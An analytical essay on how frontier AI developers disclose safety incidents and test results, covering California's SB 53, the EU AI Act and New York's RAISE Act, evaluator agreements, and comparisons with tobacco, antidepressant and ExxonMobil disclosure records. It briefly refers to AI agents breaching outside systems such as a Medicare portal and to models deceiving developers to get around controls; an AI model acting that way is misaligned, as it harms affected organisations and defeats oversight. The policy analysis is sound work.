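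OpenAI spoke quickly about Hugging Face, when it was close to being exposed, while OpenAI and Google were slow to speak about breaches that seemed less likely to come out. The pattern is loose, but it is close to what Skinner's account of bad news and lawsuits predicts. Anthropic is an exception, since nobody was about to expose it when it began its review. OpenAI's confession prompted that review but did not lead Google to speak, although Google learned of its own incidents at about the same time.

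### What the law compels

Apart from securities law, the main US disclosure requirements come from California's transparency act, SB 53, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators were involved.

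The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act therefore covers dangerous-capability results and some information about safeguards. Developers can still choose how much to disclose about ordinary benchmarks, bias, privacy, jobs and electricity. They can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

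Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

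The Hugging Face breach might have met that condition. The Medicare breach almost certainly did not, because nobody was hurt and the agent read statistics and internal files. Even when an incident qualifies, the report goes to a state office and is exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish only an annual summary without names. California's law therefore does little to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about their incidents in July.

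The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of information, but most of it goes to officials. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical records, including a model's energy use, for officials who ask. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks (dangers large enough to affect the whole European market) and report serious incidents.

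A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to send the Commission a safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most powerful models. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They also promise to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach).

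New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The final version follows California's law closely but shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

| Law | What the public must be told | What only officials must be told | What companies may keep private |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; summary of catastrophic-risk tests for each new model | Critical safety incidents; risks from internal use | Smaller incidents, full test results, social and environmental harms |
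| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training data; some summaries of safety reports | Energy use, detailed test results, serious incidents | Incidents below the threshold, most benchmark results |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework and related reports | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |

If the Medicare breach had been serious enough for the American laws to apply, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August under California's deadline and by 15 August under New York's, counting from 12 August. Its email of 10 September would have been 14 days late in California and 26 days late in New York. But neither law would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, which needed to repair its portal. Kwon told the hearing in Sydney that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and elsewhere.

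None of these laws makes a company register its safety tests before running them, as drug companies must do with most clinical trials. A developer that runs 50 tests and summarizes only the 20 with the best results could break California's ban on misleading statements, but an outsider would struggle to prove it. Illinois's audits could help if auditors can see which tests a company ran as well as which it published. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety policy, the company can still choose which tests to report.

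### Whether reports have changed

Little evidence so far shows whether these laws changed what companies write. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index predates SB 53, so it can serve only as a baseline. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades cover the act's first months, but they do not separate what companies published because of it from what they would have published anyway.

The act seems to have affected whether companies publish reports more than what the reports contain. A large developer that released a new frontier model with a late or missing system card, as happened in 2025, would now risk a penalty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already publishing most of what the law requires, so a change would be easiest to see at xAI and Meta. Researchers could compare those two companies' cards from before and after January 2026 and count how many of the later cards give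 results for risks that the earlier ones only listed.

Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked only criticism. Now the policy is binding, and in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework appeared to require. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Making these policies binding also gives cautious lawyers a reason to make the promises in them vaguer. Anthropic has written a separate framework for California, alongside the policy it treats as its real one, which could be an early sign of this.

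The European duties are harder to assess because most of the reports are confidential. Even if companies sent the Commission longer and franker reports from August 2025, their public system cards might not change. Public reports could even become shorter while private ones improve, if companies come to see officials as their main audience for bad news.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Outsiders who work inside a company could report what it leaves out, but their agreements usually let the company decide what they may publish. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine how its models had behaved, and they published their own report. Anthropic offered METR some access to the models and all the transcripts from its three incidents, but withheld most of the transcripts from the public to protect the affected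 organizations.

These reviews are valuable because readers no longer have to rely only on the company. But both companies announced their incidents before the reviewers had reported anything. The reviewers could therefore check whether each company's account was right, but they weren't revealing an incident that the company would have preferred to hide.

By late July, Irregular knew about incidents involving several developers, and probably knew more than any one of them did. It told the developers, and the affected companies also found out, but the public learned about the incident involving Google from a newspaper in September. A testing firm that depends on developers for work has an obvious reason to leave disclosure to them, and its contracts may well require it to.

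The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would have much deeper access than a contractor like Irregular, and might see an incident on the day it happens. Whether this benefits the public will depend on the terms of their access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a kind of agreement under which a developer could block publication of the findings, but the public would still learn that a review had taken place. If Google had been under such an agreement, the public would have known by August that someone had examined a set of hacking tests, and reporters would have known what to ask about.

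A stronger agreement would let evaluators publish a short notice of any serious incident after a fixed period, such as 30 days, with the technical details removed. If that period began when the companies learned of the incidents, a notice would have appeared by the end of August for Google and by 11 September for the Medicare breach. Companies would still have time to warn the affected organizations, but they could no longer decide that an incident was too minor to mention, as OpenAI did with the German wiki.

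## What tobacco, drug and oil companies disclosed, and how far AI companies resemble them

Outsiders rarely learn what AI companies have left unpublished. They know much more about tobacco, drug and oil companies. Lawsuits, a regulator and journalists have opened many of those companies' files, which let researchers compare what the companies knew with what they told the public.

In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid makers, which knew about dangers and didn't talk about them. But tobacco, drug and oil companies biased information in different ways, and some of their methods are much closer than others to anything AI companies might be doing.

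### Tobacco companies and passive smoking

By the 1980s the scientific argument about smoking had largely shifted to secondhand smoke. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California collected 106 review articles on the subject, published from 1980 to 1995, for *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Review articles summarize existing studies, so those written at about the same time had much the same evidence to draw on.

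| Authors of the review | Reviews | Found passive smoking harmless | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ties to the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| Without such ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |
| All | 106 | 39 | 37% |

The share of reviews that found no harm was 37%, but it would have been 13% without the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties. A reader who counted reviews would have thought that experts were seriously divided. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, so most readers could not have discounted the industry's contribution.

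Authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to find passive smoking harmless (94% against 13%), not 88 times, as the same news item says. The figure of 88 is an odds ratio. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94. It fell to 88 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for the article's quality, topic and year, and whether it was peer reviewed. None of those factors predicted the conclusion once industry ties were taken into account.

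The money may not have changed any scientist's mind, because the companies could have looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence. Whether it did matters when judging the scientists, but it made little difference to readers, who either way saw a minority opinion far more often than they otherwise would have.

Internal documents can show what the companies intended, which Barnes and Bero's figures cannot. In 1994 an anonymous source sent thousands of pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to a professor in San Francisco, and lawsuits by American states later forced the industry to release millions more. A Brown & Williamson memo from 1969 contains the line "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge found that the leading manufacturers had conspired for decades to deceive the public, including about second-hand smoke.

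AI companies could influence outside research in a similar way. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI faculty at four prominent universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The closest AI case to an undisclosed sponsor is OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, although FrontierMath is a test of capabilities rather than a review of harms.

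However, funding alone is weak evidence. The tobacco study was persuasive because reviewers' conclusions depended so heavily on whether they had ties to the industry. Nobody seems to have sorted reviews of AI's dangers by their writers' industry ties. The result would be hard to predict, because some of the researchers who warn most loudly about catastrophe work for AI companies or used to.

### Antidepressant trials

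To sell a new medicine in the United States, a drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it intends to use in its application. It has to specify its methods in advance and later hand over the raw data. The FDA's files therefore include unsuccessful trials as well as successful ones.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these files to check what doctors could read in medical journals. They searched for a published article on each of 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. When they couldn't find one, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter.

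The FDA judged 38 trials positive, meaning the drug clearly beat a placebo on the measure the company had chosen beforehand. It judged 24 negative and 12 questionable.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

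Doctors could read reports of 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) seemed positive. Across all 74 trials, 38 (51%) were positive.

Leaving trials out accounts for only about half of this gap. If the same 23 trials had stayed unpublished but the journals had described the other 51 as the FDA did, 37 of those 51, or 73%, would have seemed positive. Leaving trials out raised the share from 51% to 73%, and recasting failures as successes raised it from 73% to 94%. In each of the 11 recast trials, the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo on the planned measure, so the article highlighted another result that looked better. Nine of the articles did not report the planned result.

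The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as an effect size, the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The journal figure was higher for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%. Similarly, AI companies' inflated benchmark comparisons have mostly exaggerated abilities that their models do have.

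Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit articles or the journals had rejected them. Scientists in general publish positive results more readily than negative ones, a habit known as the "file drawer problem". *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) traces the term to 1979 and the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who also worked on the antidepressant study.

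At least one company put its commercial motive for not disclosing a result in writing. In 1998 the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine had trial results that did not show the drug worked in adolescents. Staff wrote in an internal memo that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to say so in the drug's official description. New York's attorney general sued the company, by then part of GlaxoSmithKline, in 2004. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing, paid $2.5 million to settle, and agreed to publish summaries of its trials.

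Andreas Lundh, Bero and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. The papers compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other backers. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50% of the other studies had favourable results, for example, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

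Sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual quality checks, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug, so careless methods did not explain the difference. But those checks can miss unfair comparisons, such as when a company tests its drug against too low a dose of a rival's. OpenAI similarly compared Astra with its memory features to models without them.

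The ratio of 1.27 is far smaller than the sevenfold difference in the tobacco reviews. Reviewers have great freedom in weighing other people's studies, whereas a trial produces data that its sponsor cannot simply argue away. AI companies' system cards contain both test results and the company's own judgment of whether those results mean the model is safe. If the older industries are a guide, these judgments are more open to bias than the test results.

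### What compulsory registration changed

If companies have to announce every trial before it starts, outsiders can see which results never appeared. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 an international group of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post basic results.

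*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | Older antidepressants | Newer antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to the FDA | 51% | 50% |
| Positive among trials in journals | 94% | 71% |
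| Failed trials that journals reported as failures | 11% | 47% |
| Exaggeration of the effect size | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Adding up the individual trials gives the 71%, since journals published 24 of the 30 and reported 17 of those as positive. The 11% reflects a slight recount of the older trials, since the 2008 figures give 8%. By either count, reporting became much more honest, but journals still reported fewer than half of the failed trials as failures.

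Registration may have led companies to publish more of the newer trials. The researchers list a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 reached a journal in some form. Six of the eight trials without a number never did. But companies probably ran many of those eight before anyone expected them to register, so attitudes may have changed along with the rules. Five of the six unpublished trials also concerned a single drug, vilazodone. The researchers think lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought substantial improvement without any new rules.

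Registering trials did not stop companies from presenting failures more favorably. Two failed trials of the drug desvenlafaxine were on the registry, but their results appeared only in an article that combined them and departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out. The combined result was positive, and the article reported the separate failures several pages into its results section.

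Some of the strongest evidence for registration comes from publicly funded research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, only two did. Better ordinary care may have made it harder to prove that new treatments work, but a fall from 57% to 8% is very large. The earlier researchers may have chosen their measures after seeing the results, even though they had no product to sell.

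Enforcement has been poor. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors posted results for 41% of the trials on time and 64% overall, and companies did better than universities. Turner and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines under the law.

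Trial registries also help only if readers check published results against them. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the researchers' original plans and found that only nine had reported their results as planned. The plans were public, but the journals' editors had apparently not checked the papers against them.

### ExxonMobil's research and its advertisements

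In 2015 journalists at Inside Climate News published internal memos in which Exxon's scientists had warned executives about global warming since 1977. Exxon's successor, ExxonMobil, denied suppressing its research. It pointed to more than 50 scientific articles by its staff and invited people to read the documents and make up their own minds.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared the company's papers and memos with advertisements that it and Mobil had placed on the opinion page of the New York Times. One author read all 187 documents and recorded whether each expressed acceptance or doubt that global warming is real and caused by people. The other independently classified a sample of 36, and the two agreed on 89% of the overall positions.

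| Kind of document | Number | Took a position | Of those, accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and pamphlets | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Newspaper advertisements | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Eighty-one percent of the advertisements that took a position expressed doubt. A typical one from 1997 argued that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

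ExxonMobil was right that it had published its research. Supran and Oreskes accept its account of what its scientists wrote, but object to what it told the public. A newspaper reader in 1997 was unlikely to look up Exxon's articles in scientific journals.

The 80% for internal documents depends on what Supran and Oreskes treated as reasonable doubt. They did not count doubts about whether warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubts about whether people caused it in documents up to 1995, because the UN's climate panel reached those conclusions in those years. Without this allowance, 11 of 18 internal documents contain statements both accepting and doubting human-caused warming. Exxon's scientists thought that warming was likely but were unsure how much there would be and when anyone could detect it. The advertisements mostly left out the scientists' view that warming was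 likely.

Nine of the 21 advertisements that expressed doubt appeared in 1997, when governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol to limit greenhouse gases, and one urged them not to rush into a decision there. This timing is better evidence that a policy dispute changed a company's public statements than any yet available about AI companies, though the count covers only one newspaper.

ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development replied for the company in the same journal, in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Swarup, 2020). According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he objected that the study mixed up Exxon and Mobil and relied on a few advertisements that the campaign group Greenpeace had picked. He also cited criticism of the method from a review that ExxonMobil had commissioned.

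Supran and Oreskes replied that they had attributed every advertisement to the right company. They added that only 4% of Mobil's advertisements concerned the climate, so the rest were irrelevant. Inside Climate News is not a neutral reporter of this exchange, because it had published many of the memos and shares a funder, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, with the 2017 study.

The objection about Mobil is partly right for 1997, because most of the internal documents came from Exxon, which was then a separate company. But a Mobil report from 1983 shows that Mobil also knew about the greenhouse effect and that it might lead to restrictions on fuel. The merged company continued to advertise doubt, and in 2000 it ran an advertisement called "Unsettled Science" that used temperature records from the Sargasso Sea. The scientist who produced the records called this "very misleading", because one part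 of the ocean doesn't represent the whole planet.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 of the company's projections, found in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003, with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as forecasts by universities and governments.

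This makes the advertisements harder to defend, but it also weakens the claim that Exxon kept its forecasts secret. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and independent scientists were making the same predictions. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* quotes a company spokesman as saying that ExxonMobil's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. The study largely supports him, but his answer does not explain the advertisements. The early forecasts also look better in hindsight, because nobody in 1982 could know how accurate they would prove. The study discloses that two of the three researchers have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies.

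ExxonMobil did win a major case about its statements to investors. The company had told them that its plans included an assumed cost of carbon to allow for future climate rules, and New York's attorney general accused it of using different figures internally. In December 2019, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not proved any misstatement or omission that misled a reasonable investor (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The state had investigated for three and a half years and obtained millions of pages, but it produced no investor who claimed to have been misled.

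ExxonMobil's lawyer Anderson (2020) sent the ruling to another court as proof that the company had been the target of a political campaign. The judge called the case "ill-conceived", and the state did not appeal. But he also wrote that it was a securities fraud case, not a climate change case, and it covered only statements made between 2013 and 2016. The ruling therefore does not settle whether newspaper readers were misled in 1997. Massachusetts had sued separately, accusing the company of deceiving consumers as well as shareholders, according to E&E News' *N.Y. loses ’round one,’ but fight against Big Oil isn’t over*.

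A company can be more careful about what it tells investors than what it tells newspaper readers, because investors can sue it and newspaper readers usually can't. Anthropic's S-1 gives a bleak description of the company's own safety tests, which would fit that pattern.

### How well the comparisons fit AI

| | Tobacco | Antidepressants | ExxonMobil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of bias | Outside reviewers with industry ties | Missing and recast trials | Different messages to different audiences | Disputed |
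| Record that exposed it | Documents from lawsuits and leaks | The FDA's files | Company archives and published papers | No complete record |
| State of knowledge about harm | Well established for smokers | Measured in trials | Forecast, later confirmed | Some observed, the worst forecast |
| Whether danger helps to sell the product | No | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
| Whether outsiders can test for harm | Yes, but slowly | With difficulty before approval | Yes | Yes for released models, rarely for internal ones |

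A company can fairly be accused of having "known" something only if it was possible to know it. For example, OpenAI knew in August 2026 that an agent had entered the Medicare portal, and a developer knows when its model has failed a safety test. But nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a company that omits an employee's estimate of that risk from its prospectus is withholding an opinion.

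Exxon's scientists were also forecasting, so oil is a closer comparison than tobacco for the gravest AI risks. But independent groups using the same physics had reached similar answers about warming, and later temperatures confirmed them. AI researchers have no comparable method for calculating the chance of losing control of a model, and their estimates vary enormously.

The tobacco comparison is weakest where danger attracts customers. A security firm may buy a model because it can break into networks, whereas nobody bought cigarettes because they caused cancer. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, which a company behaving like a cigarette maker would have kept quiet about. The comparison works better for harms that make a product look bad, such as a chatbot encouraging compulsive use. The allegation that Meta's lawyers told researchers not to collect some data about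 children is closer to the tobacco industry's conduct than anything in a system card.

Outsiders can also check AI companies' claims much faster. Epidemiologists needed decades to measure the effects of smoking, and the typical older antidepressant trial needed about 150 patients. Anyone with access to a released model can run hundreds of tests in an afternoon, as the teams behind independent benchmarks do, so a developer that hides a common failure risks being caught early. Models that only insiders use are more like drugs before approval, when the manufacturer controls the supply. But the FDA sees the results of drug trials, while no American regulator receives all the test results for an internal model.

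ExxonMobil became less candid as its audience grew, and AI companies sometimes do the same, as when OpenAI gave the details of Astra's harness only in a footnote. But they are sometimes more candid with the wider audience. OpenAI seems to have been more open about jailbreaks in public than with officials in Brussels, and Amodei's essays are more alarming than Anthropic's S-1. No chief executive of ExxonMobil or the tobacco companies published long warnings about the product while selling it.

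The three histories are also a biased sample. People remember these industries because someone caught them, and an industry that reported its problems honestly would not have become a well-known warning. This selection affects the antidepressant studies less, because they covered every trial that met set criteria, whether or not a scandal followed. But antidepressants may be an extreme case, since Turner and colleagues note that similar studies of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety found less bias.

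Overall, drug companies are the closest match to AI companies. Like AI developers, they test their own products, which usually do something useful, and decide how to present the results. The published record can end up far too favourable without anyone planning it. One team loses interest in a disappointing trial, another picks the most flattering measure, and each decision can seem reasonable. Government-funded researchers made similar choices, so removing the profit motive would probably not remove the bias from system cards.

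The drug studies are more direct evidence of a bias towards good news than of a bias against risk information. They compared journal articles with the FDA's conclusions about whether the drugs worked, and a drug's effectiveness corresponds to an AI model's capabilities. There is less evidence on side effects, although Turner's group had earlier found that articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious side effects incompletely or inconsistently with the FDA's files.

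An AI developer also has fewer excuses for not publishing a result. A drug company could say a journal had rejected its article, but an AI developer publishes its own system card, with no limit on length.

The biggest difference is that AI developers run far more tests than drug companies. The FDA's files on 12 drugs contained 74 relevant trials, each with a main measure chosen in advance. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs for security incidents, and developers test many unfinished versions of each model. AI testing has no obvious equivalent of "every trial", so a registry would first have to define which tests count. A loose definition would let a developer leave out failed tests by calling them practice runs.
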